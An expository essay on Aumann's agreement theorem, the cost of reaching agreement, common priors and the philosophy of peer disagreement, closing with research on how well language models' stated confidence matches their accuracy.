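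Neither of the first two announcements told the listener anything new about the state. Bob knew the state was one of the first four, and Ann's credence is 1/3 in all of them. Ann knew it was one of the first three, and Bob's credence is 1/2 in all of those. So each already knew the other's credence, and they still disagreed. But Bob thought the state might be 4, and in that state Ann could not have told whether his credence was 1/2 or 0. He therefore didn't know that she knew his credence, so his credence was not common knowledge. Announcing the two credences made them common knowledge, and only then could Bob learn something from hearing Ann repeat hers.

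Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. In some of their examples, both people repeat the same conflicting credences round after round and agree only at the last step.

### Why the theorem holds

A fact is common knowledge in state 1 if it holds in every state that a chain from 1 can reach, where each step leads to a state that Ann or Bob can't exclude. For example, Ann can't exclude 3 in state 1, Bob can't exclude 4 in state 3, Ann can't exclude 6 in state 4, Bob can't exclude 8 in state 6, and Ann can't exclude 9 in state 8. Before Ann and Bob speak, such chains reach all nine states. Ann's credence is 0 in three of them, so it is not common knowledge that her credence is 1/3.

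Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in a claim A is a and Bob's is b. Let S be the set of all states that the chains reach. S consists of whole groups of Ann's, and in each of these groups the claim has probability a. It must then have probability a over S as a whole, in the same way that a country where a third of the people in every town are left-handed has a third left-handed people overall. In symbols,

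P(A and S) = a × P(S).

S also consists of whole groups of Bob's, so P(A and S) = b × P(S), and therefore a = b. The proof relies on the common prior when it uses the same P in both equations. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is so simple.

### What one person can learn from another's number

To reach agreement in this way, Bob works out what Ann must have seen to have her credence and treats that as evidence, rather than bargaining with her as if over a price. The LessWrong post *We Can't Disagree Forever*, about Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's paper of the same name, gives an example in which two people who agree from the start both become more confident. A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on the favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Ann and Bob are each shown one of the two flips at random,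 and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both have credence 0.90 that the coin favours heads. When Ann announces this, Bob infers that she saw heads too, perhaps on the other flip, and his credence rises to about 0.94.

If they had told each other which flips they saw, they would have ended at a credence of 0.90 if they had seen the same flip, or about 0.99 if they had seen different ones. So 0.94 is the best they can do by exchanging credences alone.

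A listener often can't easily infer how much evidence a credence rests on. In Aumann's own example, two people toss a coin of unknown bias, and neither knows how many tosses the other has made. Someone who starts out considering every bias equally likely will have credence 2/3 that the next toss lands heads, whether she has seen one head or three heads and a tail. A listener who hears "2/3" therefore has to weigh these possibilities, and will probably need several more rounds. Polemarchakis later showed that almost any two lists of credences can occur in such a conversation, as long as they are equally long and end with the same number. An outsider therefore can't tell from erratic numbers alone that the speakers are reasoning badly.

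### Agreement without truth

Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Ann sees one and Bob sees the other. Whichever side they see, each has credence 1/2 that the coins match. They agree at once, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's credence, because it would have been 1/2 whichever side the other saw, but they would know whether the coins match if they told each other what they saw.

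Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the coins land heads 51% of the time, Ann will say 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so Bob can work out what she saw. For almost every choice of probabilities, the announced credences reveal all the relevant evidence in one step. This works only if people state their credences exactly and listeners can decode them. If Ann rounds to the nearest tenth, she will say 0.5 in both cases.

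A common prior can also be wrong. Two desert forecasters who both start each morning with credence 0.7 in rain will agree every day, even though it hardly ever rains. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states Aumann's theorem for people whose prior is "common and correct", but the proof requires only a common prior.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examines when an estimate people agree on is also approximately correct. Partial answers exist for people whose pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning roughly that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two thermometers in the same room are substitutes. The two coins are the opposite, since each is useless without the other.

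In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad an agreed decision can be. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic program might each see part of the evidence about a patient and exchange messages before someone chooses a treatment. Both want the same outcome, which has a value between −1 and 1. If they would need to exchange at least c bits to choose perfectly, then in some cases they agree immediately on a choice whose expected value is only 2^(−c/2), which is 1/32 when c is 10.

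They could keep talking until the action they agree on can no longer change. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that this guarantees a value of at least 2^(−c/2), but the number of rounds may grow in proportion to the number of things each might have observed. With a million possible observations, that could mean about a million rounds, even though each could describe what it saw in 20 bits.

They also found a method that does not aim at agreement. It sorts each side's possible observations into a limited number of groups, chosen so that any short conversation achieves almost the same value whether it is about the groups or the original observations. A computer can then search for a good conversation about the groups. If some short conversation achieves a given value, the method quickly finds one that comes close to it. The length of the conversation it finds does not depend on the number of possible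 observations, but it grows exponentially with the number of bits in the shortest conversation that achieves the given value. Bedaywi and colleagues show that no fast method can avoid this growth in general when the decisions have to be perfect, assuming, as is standard, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Like Aumann, they assume that both sides know the probabilities of all the observations.

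### How long agreement takes with a common prior

Aumann's theorem might be irrelevant in practice if the conversation had to last for centuries. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find this, and proved the opposite. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns announcing their credences and are content to end up within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Then at most

1/(δε²)

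messages are enough, however many states there are. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 messages.

The proof uses the square of each person's credence, averaged over the states according to the prior. This average rises as a person learns. For example, if someone has credence 0.5, the average starts at 0.25. If she expects evidence that will move her credence to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the average becomes (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The rise of 0.16 equals the fall in her expected Brier penalty, from 0.25 to 0.09.

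Once Bob has heard Ann's credence, the average square of his credence exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared difference between the two. If their credences still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, that average squared difference is more than δε². So each message that leaves them this far apart raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. In the nine-state exchange, the average square is 2/27 for Ann at the start, 3/27 for Bob after he hears her, and 4/27 for Ann after she hears him. It is still 4/27 for Bob at the end, when they agree.

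An exact credence might take infinitely many digits to write down. Aaronson therefore also considered two-bit messages, in which the speaker says only whether their credence is well above, well below or close to that of an onlooker who had heard the whole conversation. This multiplies the bound by 3,072, a factor Aaronson did not try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is then about three million messages.

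Aaronson calculates the probability 1 − δ from the common prior, so he proved only that two people can expect to agree, judging by that prior. If the prior gives almost no probability to the actual state, they may take far longer to agree.

Arguments between real people look very different. Aaronson illustrates this with a result by the economist Robin Hanson. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann replies that she thinks it is 90%. Most people in her place would hope to move Bob to perhaps 15%. Aaronson writes that she should expect him to move to 90% on average. That expectation is correct for an onlooker who shares their prior and has heard only Ann's number, but not always for Ann, who knows more than the onlooker can infer from that number. In the nine-state exchange, she announces 1/3 and knows that Bob will answer 1/2, but his answers average 1/3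 over all six states in which she would have said 1/3.

Aaronson also considered reasoners with limited computing power, who must estimate their credences by sampling possible states. Two such reasoners could agree by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2, so he required that nobody who saw their evidence and the transcript could reliably tell them apart from ideal reasoners. A small error in a credence near a threshold could change a message completely, so he had them add random noise to their messages, much as the logical inductor's self-trust theorem blurs its threshold. The time they need still doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, that exponent is a billion, so the method is too slow to use in practice.

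### Without a common prior, and between people and AI

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and applies the theory to agreement between people and AI systems. He considers N agents, some of them human, and M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree when their expected scores on every objective are within ε of each other, with high probability. If each objective concerns D possible states, he gives an upper bound on the number of messages of the order of

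MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first part of the work is reaching a common prior, and it grows with the number of states. It can be enormous, since 30 yes-or-no facts already make about a billion states. The second part is a conversation like Aaronson's.

The upper bound shows only that agreement never needs more messages than this. Nayebi also proved that in some cases any method needs at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits, an amount that doesn't depend on the number of states, D. His lower bounds depend on D only for particular kinds of conversation, such as those in which the agents first construct a common prior in a certain way and no single bit changes anyone's probabilities by more than a fixed factor.

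Nayebi concludes that trying to give an AI system "all human values" is intractable, and that people should agree on a small set of objectives first. The general lower bound supports this only if the number of values is astronomically large, such as one for every state of the world. For a thousand values, two agents and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 27,000 bits, up to a constant factor, or roughly two pages of text. In the comments on his post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a reader objected that a language model could learn most of what it needs to know about human values from its training text. Nayebi replied that the bits have to be acquired at some point. The reader answered that some bits are much easier to acquire than others, which seems right, because the theorem counts bits without considering how hard they are to acquire.

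His results on limited computing power are more discouraging. He estimates that his version of Aaronson's method would need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, even for two agents with a common prior and a tolerance of ½. This estimate covers only one method and doesn't prove that every method is so slow. He also shows that agents that learn by sampling can easily miss rare states, and he recommends concentrating tests on the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous. That advice is sensible whether or not the exact bounds matter in practice.

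The first part of his upper bound also has a difficulty. The proof relies on the claim that, as long as the agents disagree, some message will eventually surprise one of them and rule out a state. It is hard to see how this covers people with different priors and no private evidence. If Ann's prior for rain is 0.9, Bob's is 0.1 and both know this, their disagreement doesn't come from evidence that a message could reveal, so neither will be surprised however often they repeat their numbers.

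### Whether truth-seekers must share a prior

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people have no rational basis for different credences unless they have received different information. Aumann relied on this view but noted that his own theorem might count against it, because people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He thought this evidence inconclusive because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors, like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found, and so not take each other's probabilities at face value.

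One argument for a common prior traces the differences between two people's priors back to their causes. If the priors differ because the two had different teachers, we can go back to before they met those teachers and treat the teaching as evidence that each has since received. If we repeat this for every influence, only something like genes is left. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen pursued the argument this far, and Aaronson asks how much confidence anyone should have in an opinion that different genes would have reversed.

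Hanson developed this with the idea of a pre-prior, a probability distribution over the priors one might have had. Suppose a gene makes Ann start with a high credence in rain, another makes Bob start with a low one, and chance decided who got which. If Ann accepts that her gene has nothing to do with the weather, she has no reason to prefer her prior to Bob's. She can reasonably keep it only if she thinks it arose in a way connected with the truth. Bob can then reasonably keep his only if he disagrees with her about where their priors came from.

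Aaronson rejects the common prior, at least as a way to explain why people disagree. If a person's present credences have to come from her original prior, she is bound by the prior she had when she was two months old, and it isn't clear why she should be. It is also unclear what would determine the common prior. Human genes can't, because a prior that covers everything must also give some probability to having an alien's experiences, and a human and an alien would have no reason to hold different priors before they knew which of the two they were. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a basis in logic, giving more probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could produce. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, which someone would have to choose.

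Aaronson doesn't conclude that every prior is equally rational, since almost any belief would then be rational for someone. He replies to Hanson that Ann can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without having to believe it.

This answer seems too quick for an agent that cares above all about truth. If Ann learns that only a random gene made her more confident than Bob, that is higher-order evidence, and she should respond to it as she would to any other news about her reliability. But Hanson's argument doesn't provide a common prior either. Two people can also have different pre-priors, and if each uses their own to judge whose prior was more likely to be accurate, each may favour their own prior, as with Lewis's immodest methods. So truth-seekers have a reason to give up differences that they regard as accidental, but nobody has shown that this would leave them with a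 single prior.

### Beliefs that no shared model can include

A common prior also has to cover what Ann and Bob believe about each other. In the nine-state example, both knew from the start which states the other could tell apart. Aumann held that this assumption does not limit his result, because the full description of a state can include what each person knows in it. Aaronson worried that if Ann's and Bob's brains each store n bits, neither seems to have enough room to represent all the possible states of both. He replied that only a small part of a brain usually matters to a given conversation, but he left the worry unresolved.

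Larger brains would not remove a second problem, which Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published in 2006. Bob assumes something, in their sense, if it is his strongest belief, so that everything else he believes follows from it. They asked whether the following could be true:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

In a two-person version of the liar paradox, Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Suppose she is also aware of her own beliefs. If she believes his assumption is wrong, then she must also think it is right, because it says that she has this belief. That is a contradiction. If she doesn't believe his assumption is wrong, she knows that she doesn't, so she must think he is wrong to assume that she does, which is also a contradiction. Nobody can have this combination of beliefs, although each part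 of it is easy to understand.

Part of the difficulty is that Ann and Bob can't both have enough states of mind to make every possible assumption about each other. Suppose Bob could be in one of three states of mind. Ann might assume that he is in a particular one of them, in one of some two, or in any of the three, which makes seven possible assumptions. She therefore needs at least seven states of mind. Bob then needs at least 127 to make every possible assumption about Ann, she then needs more again, and so on without end. Having infinitely many states doesn't help, because even an infinite set has more subsets than members.

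This problem can remain even if the model has to include only the assumptions that Ann and Bob can put into words, which are far fewer. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that if Ann and Bob's language has the ordinary logical words, such as "not", "and" and "every", and can describe what each of them believes, every model of their beliefs leaves out some assumption that the language can express. A complete model is possible if the language has no word for "not", but then it can't express that someone is wrong.

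Aumann's theorem is still true, because its proof works in any model with a common prior, including the one with nine states. But no single model can allow for everything Ann and Bob could say about each other's beliefs.

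## Whether disagreement should weaken trust in oneself

Five friends add a 20% tip to their dinner bill and split it equally. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they don't, each is right as often as the other. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel as confident as usual. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argued that each should now think $43 and $45 about equally likely.

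Aumann's theorem is about ideal reasoners who have seen different evidence, so it doesn't apply to the two diners, who have seen the same bill. At least one of them has made a mistake. The friend's answer is therefore higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has reasoned, like the nurse's remark to the sleepless doctor. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that if such evidence should affect ordinary beliefs at all, people should probably become less confident in their own answers in disagreements like this one.

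Philosophers call the two diners epistemic peers. On the usual definition, peers have exactly the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, which rarely happens. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) uses a definition that is easier to meet. You count someone as a peer on a question if you think, before considering it, that the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed.

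*No Hope for Conciliationism* defines conciliationism as the view that a rational person must become less confident or suspend belief when an acknowledged peer disagrees. Elga's equal weight view is a strong version, on which a peer's conclusion counts exactly as much as one's own. Philosophers who think a person may sometimes remain as confident as before are called steadfast.

### Why a peer's answer should count equally

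Christensen compared the diners to two people whose watches are the same model and have been equally reliable. If one watch reads 4:10 and the other 4:20, neither person should trust her own watch more because it is on her wrist. A diner can follow her own calculation and not her friend's, but this gives her no extra reason to trust her answer. She knew before she started that she would find her own reasoning convincing, and she still thought that in a disagreement she would be wrong as often as he would.

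In Elga's second argument, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You count him as a peer, and nobody tells you who won. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70. You would conclude that you are the better judge, though you had compared your opinions only with his. Roxanne made the same mistake when she checked her petrol gauge against its own readings.

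A more relaxed response is that both people can be reasonable. Christensen described two doctors who agree on all the facts about a patient. One has credence 0.65 in the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other has credence 0.65 in the one that fits the data better. If the simpler diagnosis is right, the patient needs an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thought the first doctor could not prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion just as well as her own. She should either find fault with his weighing of the evidence or move towards his view.

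### Judging the other person independently

Sometimes it is reasonable to think that the other person made the mistake. If the friend had announced that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could stay confident that he was wrong. In general, Christensen requires her to judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on her reasoning about the disputed question. She may not argue that her friend must have miscalculated because the answer is $43, but she may consider that she has checked her answer against the total, that such checks are very reliable, and that he probably didn't do one.

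According to Elga, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have had before thinking about the question, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances. For example, your friend's answer to a sum might seem absurd to you, and before doing the sum you would have expected to be right in such a case. But if each of you found the other's answer absurd, and past cases like that had gone either way equally often, you should go back to thinking that you and your friend are equally likely to be right.

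Being very confident in your own answer is not enough reason to dismiss the other person's. In another of Christensen's cases, a friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. The ticket's number is the sum of three numbers printed on it. You add them and find that the ticket has lost, but your friend adds them and announces that it has won. Suppose each of you makes a mistake in one sum in 100, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of the million possible numbers. The prior chance that the ticket won and only you made a mistake was about one in 100 million. The chance that it lost and her mistake produced the winning number was about the same. So you should now think it about 50% likely that the ticket has won.

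The independence requirement becomes hard to apply when a dispute covers too many of a person's beliefs. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen considered a person with strong evidence of having taken a drug that makes people wildly wrong about everything, including how to avoid its effects. He said he did not know what it would be rational for that person to believe. If they set aside every opinion the drug might have affected, they would have nothing left to judge with. *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* still argues that the requirement, properly understood, doesn't have the unwelcome consequences that critics fear.

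The number of people who disagree also matters less than it may seem. If your friends always think alike, learning that a second one disagrees with you adds nothing to what you learned from the first. Similarly, when a stubborn friend repeats his opinion, you have no further reason to change yours, because you already knew he would repeat it.

Elga's definition of a peer could also cover a computer program, because it depends only on how likely the adviser is to be right. A forecaster who has been right in half of many disagreements with a program should give its next forecast as much weight as a human peer's. But ten copies of the program that always make the same mistakes would count as one adviser.

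### Whether the original evidence still matters

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected to the equal weight view in a chapter of *Disagreement* (2010), edited by Feldman and Warfield. Suppose two peers study the same evidence for a hypothesis, and one has credence 0.2 while the other has 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2. After they meet, they still have that evidence, along with new information about what each of them concluded from it. Kelly found it implausible that the original evidence should now make no difference. He agreed that the first person should perhaps become somewhat more confident in the hypothesis, but not that both should move equally far.

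In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer has 0.7 and the other 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 seems reasonable even though both misread the evidence. A conciliationist could reply that peers must split the difference, but that doing so does not make their credence reasonable if their original opinions were not. Kelly answered that in the first case the two people would then end up with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, yet only one of them would be reasonable.

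In the first case, the Brier score can measure how compromise affects each person's accuracy. Suppose that hypotheses with this much support turn out true 20% of the time. The better judge has an expected penalty of 0.16 if she stays at 0.2, and the other person has one of 0.52 if he stays at 0.8. If both move to 0.5, each has an expected penalty of 0.25, so compromise raises the better judge's penalty by 0.09 and lowers the other person's by 0.27. If neither can tell which of them judged the evidence better, each should expect a penalty of 0.34 from standing firm, the average of 0.16 and 0.52, and only 0.25 from compromise.

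Kelly is therefore right about what the evidence supports, but his view doesn't help a person who can't tell whether she has read it correctly. Sliwa and Horowitz's advice to Ana, who had misread her evidence without knowing it, had the same problem. The calculation also doesn't show that the exact midpoint is always best. If the two peers who settled on 0.8 had known that people in their field tend to overrate that kind of evidence, both should have gone lower.

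Kelly also argued that the equal weight view depends on the uniqueness thesis, which says that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in each claim. If 0.7 and a slightly lower credence are both reasonable, he saw no reason for two people who hold them to change their minds when they meet. Elga denied that his view depends on uniqueness. Someone who wants the truth mainly needs to know which credence is likely to be more accurate, and she can ask this even if both are reasonable.

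### Trust in one's own judgement and in other people's

In the same collection, Ralph Wedgwood defended a steadfast view of moral disagreements. Two people who agree on all the other facts and reason equally well might still have different moral intuitions, and so disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat for pleasure. At most one is right, and upbringing or culture may have misled the other in a way that further reflection will not reveal, since his intuitions fit together just as well. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that a person who finds such a conflict should be neutral unless she has independent grounds to suspect the other's judgement.

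Wedgwood rejected Sidgwick's principle. He argued that it is rational to have a fundamental trust in one's own intuitions, and impossible to have the same kind of trust in another person's. This is plausible as a description of how people think. A person's own intuition can influence her beliefs directly, whereas someone else's can do so only once she believes that he has it. But this difference doesn't make her intuitions more accurate than his. If she thinks that only chance gave her one upbringing and him another, she is in the same position as either of Hanson's two people with different genes.

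Wedgwood suggested that we could treat other people's opinions as ordinary evidence, with no special rule for disagreement. That seems right, but it doesn't favour keeping one's own view unchanged. If a reasoner believes that another person is as likely as she is to be right when they disagree, the ordinary rules of probability require her to give the two opinions equal weight. She can avoid this only by denying that the other person is that reliable.

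Richard Foley used self-trust to argue for trust in others. Everyone has to rely on her own faculties without independent proof that they are reliable, and other people's faculties are broadly similar. A person who trusts her own therefore has some reason to believe what others believe, even if she knows nothing about their track records. Linda Zagzebski developed the argument further, holding that it would be inconsistent to trust oneself but not others who seem to have the same qualities.

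A critic could reply that a person has to use her own faculties but can choose whether to use anyone else's. This makes self-trust unavoidable, but it gives her no reason to think that her faculties are better. If she trusts them because she thinks they are suited to finding the truth, she has to explain why other people's similar faculties are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related principle of impartiality, on which the mere fact that a belief is one's own is no better a reason to hold it than the fact that someone else holds it.

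Foley thought that this initial trust usually disappears when the other person disagrees with us, because he then seems unreliable from our point of view. He made an exception for people we know to be equally well placed, and recommended suspending belief when they disagree with us. Christensen replied that disagreement is as much evidence of our own mistake as of the other person's. Foley's argument gives a stranger's opinion some weight when we know nothing about his abilities, but it doesn't show that he is a peer.

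### A rule that requires doubt about itself

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, and many of its defenders regard some of its critics as peers. Conciliationism therefore seems to require these defenders to lose confidence in it. In his chapter of Feldman and Warfield's collection, Elga accepted this objection to any version of conciliationism that applies to every subject.

Elga adapted Lewis's example of consumer magazines. Suppose a magazine recommends only toaster X, but also tells its readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of the first magazine's advice. A method for responding to evidence has the same problem if it ever recommends a competing method. Suppose a conciliationist has a friend who thinks that one should never change one's mind because of a disagreement, and she respects him enough that her method requires her to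 adopt his. If a peer then disagrees with her about the chance of rain, her original method requires her to move towards the peer's view, but it has also required her to adopt a method on which she should keep her own. Elga thought that becoming only partly convinced by the friend leads to the same conflict, because a change in her confidence in her method should also change how she responds to later disagreements.

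Elga's solution was that people should give ground on most subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. He argued that this exception, though it looks like special pleading, is justified because any fundamental method must treat itself as correct to give consistent advice. Similarly, a consumer magazine can rank itself first every year without breaking its own standards, because it would contradict itself if it recommended one toaster as the best while calling a rival magazine's different choice better.

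Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that this defence fails. He also rejects John Pittard's argument that the reasons for deferring to others don't extend to disagreements about disagreement. Elga's argument shows that some exception is needed for consistency. But a rule never to listen to anyone can be defended in the same way, so the argument gives us no reason to think that conciliationism is true. The reasons for compromise at the restaurant also seem to apply among philosophers. They have read the same arguments, at least one side is mistaken, and exempting the rule doesn't make its defenders more likely to be right.

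Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, proposed a weaker rule, under which a peer's disagreement always counts against a belief, but other evidence can cancel this effect without casting doubt on the peer. What a person should believe then depends on everything she knows, so she no longer faces two conflicting recommendations. This avoids the inconsistency but leaves open how much the defenders of conciliationism should doubt it. Christensen said in his interview that he is less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent philosophers in the field accepted it, but he suspects he is still a little more confident than it allows.

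An exception for the rule alone may not be enough, because people can also disagree about who is a peer. Suppose you count a friend as your peer in judging people's abilities, and he says he is much worse at it than you are. If you move towards his view, you lose part of your reason for moving. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, argues that most of the proposed solutions leave conciliationism with a further problem, similar in structure to the self-undermining one.

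### How far this resembles the limits in logic

Elga's conclusion is compatible with Löb's theorem. He held that a coherent method can't recommend a rival over itself, and the theorem implies that a consistent reasoner can't certify itself. A reasoner can meet both conditions by doing neither, as Peano arithmetic does. Elga's conciliationist goes further by keeping her confidence in her rule even when people she respects give reasons against it.

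The closest similarity is in the remedy. In a hierarchy of knowledge, no level contains claims about itself. Elga's rule similarly applies to disagreements about the weather or politics but not to disagreements about the rule itself.

The analogy fails when a reasoner judges its own rules to be faulty. The theory T, with its false axiom about Peano arithmetic, is consistent even though it proves that it isn't, and that proof doesn't oblige anyone to stop using T. Conciliationism has a problem because it is advice about what to believe, and a person can't follow two incompatible pieces of advice. The problem also depends on what people happen to think, since defenders of conciliationism would have no disagreement to respond to if every respected philosopher accepted it. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, whatever people think.

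### How much to defer to other people

If a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own, the opinions of 99 peers together count 99 times as much. Elga raised the worries that, on this view, people would have to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question and might as well form their opinions by taking a poll.

Elga's answer was that people have fewer peers on controversial questions than they think. Someone who disagrees with you about abortion probably also disagrees with you about many related moral questions. If you set aside only your reasoning about abortion, you may still think he is wrong about most of the others, and so not count him as a peer. This answer is risky for someone who wants the truth, because it lets her downgrade an opponent for disagreeing with her on many questions at once. Elga's own argument about the horse races forbids something close to that.

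Some people accept the consequence and recommend a strong form of modesty, on which a person's credence in almost any claim should match the balance of opinion among the best-informed people, with her own conviction counting as a single vote among equals. They argue that her reasons have already shaped her vote, so adjusting the result in her favour would count those reasons twice. Averaging also reduces error. If 100 people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical error of the average is a tenth of the typical individual error. Averaging doesn't remove errors that they all share.

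Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of modesty. He thinks people should consider whether a group of experts had the means and incentives to get a particular question right. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, which he believed was too tight. He thought an outsider could reasonably side with the economists who criticised it, because the bank's officials had little to gain personally from a better policy. But critics of experts often have biases of their own, so an outsider also needs a record of how often she was right when she overruled experts.

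Neither approach removes the need for one's own judgement. Someone who defers to the experts on nutrition still has to decide who the experts are, whether they really agree, and whether they reached their conclusions independently. If she has judged these things badly before, she can distrust her choice of experts as much as her other opinions, but she still has to choose.

One can also accept that rationality requires equal weight and still value self-trust for its own sake. On this view, a person who thinks a question through and stands by her conclusion is admirable in a way that can affect what she ought to believe all things considered. A person who changed her mind after every poll would lack this quality, even if her beliefs were more accurate. That may be a good reason to stand by a conclusion for someone who cares about several things, but it can't persuade an agent that wants above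 all to believe what is true.

Such an agent might still have a reason to defend unpopular ideas. If every scientist gave up a theory as soon as most colleagues rejected it, nobody would find the evidence that might vindicate it. Catherine Elgin, also in Feldman and Warfield's collection, suggests thinking about disagreement in terms of what people accept, not what they believe. A scientist could then have credence 0.3 in a theory because her peers doubt it, and still accept it as the basis for her next five years of work.

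## What present AI systems show about trusting their own beliefs

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. It learns which pieces tend to follow which from a large amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further to give answers that people prefer. These programs produce answers to questions, estimates of their own confidence, ratings of each other's answers and sometimes descriptions of their own workings. Researchers can check much of this output against the facts, which nobody can do for an imagined ideal reasoner.

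### Which of the theorems apply

A language model is not a formal system with fixed axioms, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't apply to it directly. It usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so it may answer yes to a question and then no when someone asks again. Such a contradiction would make a formal system useless, but a language model that contradicts itself on one subject can still be right about most others.

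It is also unclear whether a model has a fixed set of beliefs behind its answers. Researchers look for such beliefs with probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence to estimate whether the sentence is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested probes on sentences that followed supporting, contradicting or irrelevant text. Irrelevant text often changed the probes' estimates. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and that a system might well keep track of the truth because this helps it reach other goals. In the experiments below, a model's "belief" means only the answer it gives in a particular setting, with the confidence it states.

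The theorems limit what anyone could guarantee about such a system. Suppose developers let a model assert only what a proof checker had accepted. Its assertions would then form a formal system, and if that system was consistent, the model could not prove in general that they were true. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem covers any program, so even a language model that never made mistakes would have to answer "don't know" to some questions about itself. But the theorems don't explain a model's everyday errors, such as giving the wrong date for a battle.

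A toy experiment shows the difference between errors that follow from Tarski's theorem and ordinary ones. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma used 120 sentences to train a probe for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly. Its only mistakes were about simple arithmetic, such as five times seven being thirty-five, and Tarski's theorem doesn't explain those. Jansma also tested the probe on sentences about its own scores, such as one stating that the probe scores that very sentence as "false". Any verdict on that sentence is wrong, for the reason Tarski gave, and the probe's scores for such sentences were erratic.

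### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could state well-calibrated confidences when asked in the right way. More recent models differ widely in their calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times on 200 four-option questions, asking each time for an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

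Someone who guesses at random among four options and gives each guess a credence of 0.25 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. If it had given the same answers with a confidence of 0.5 in each, it would have scored 0.25, however many were right. Egan and Elga proved that a coherent reasoner who is certain of its own credences can't believe that it is doing this badly, but it can still be doing so.

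The Brier score rewards a model both for knowing the answers and for recognizing when it knows them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been calibrated, with a penalty of 0.143. Its actual penalty was lower, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. On the unknowable questions, the best models were too cautious. They stated 25% confidence but guessed correctly far more often than that.

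Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and registered their plan in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers, and 79% of those answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and substantially underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

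Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age. The models also had to estimate how likely their guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, so that only the difficulty changed between versions of the question. The actual probabilities came from American life tables. For the hardest version, within one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. Across all versions, the five models that reason at length before answering had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%.

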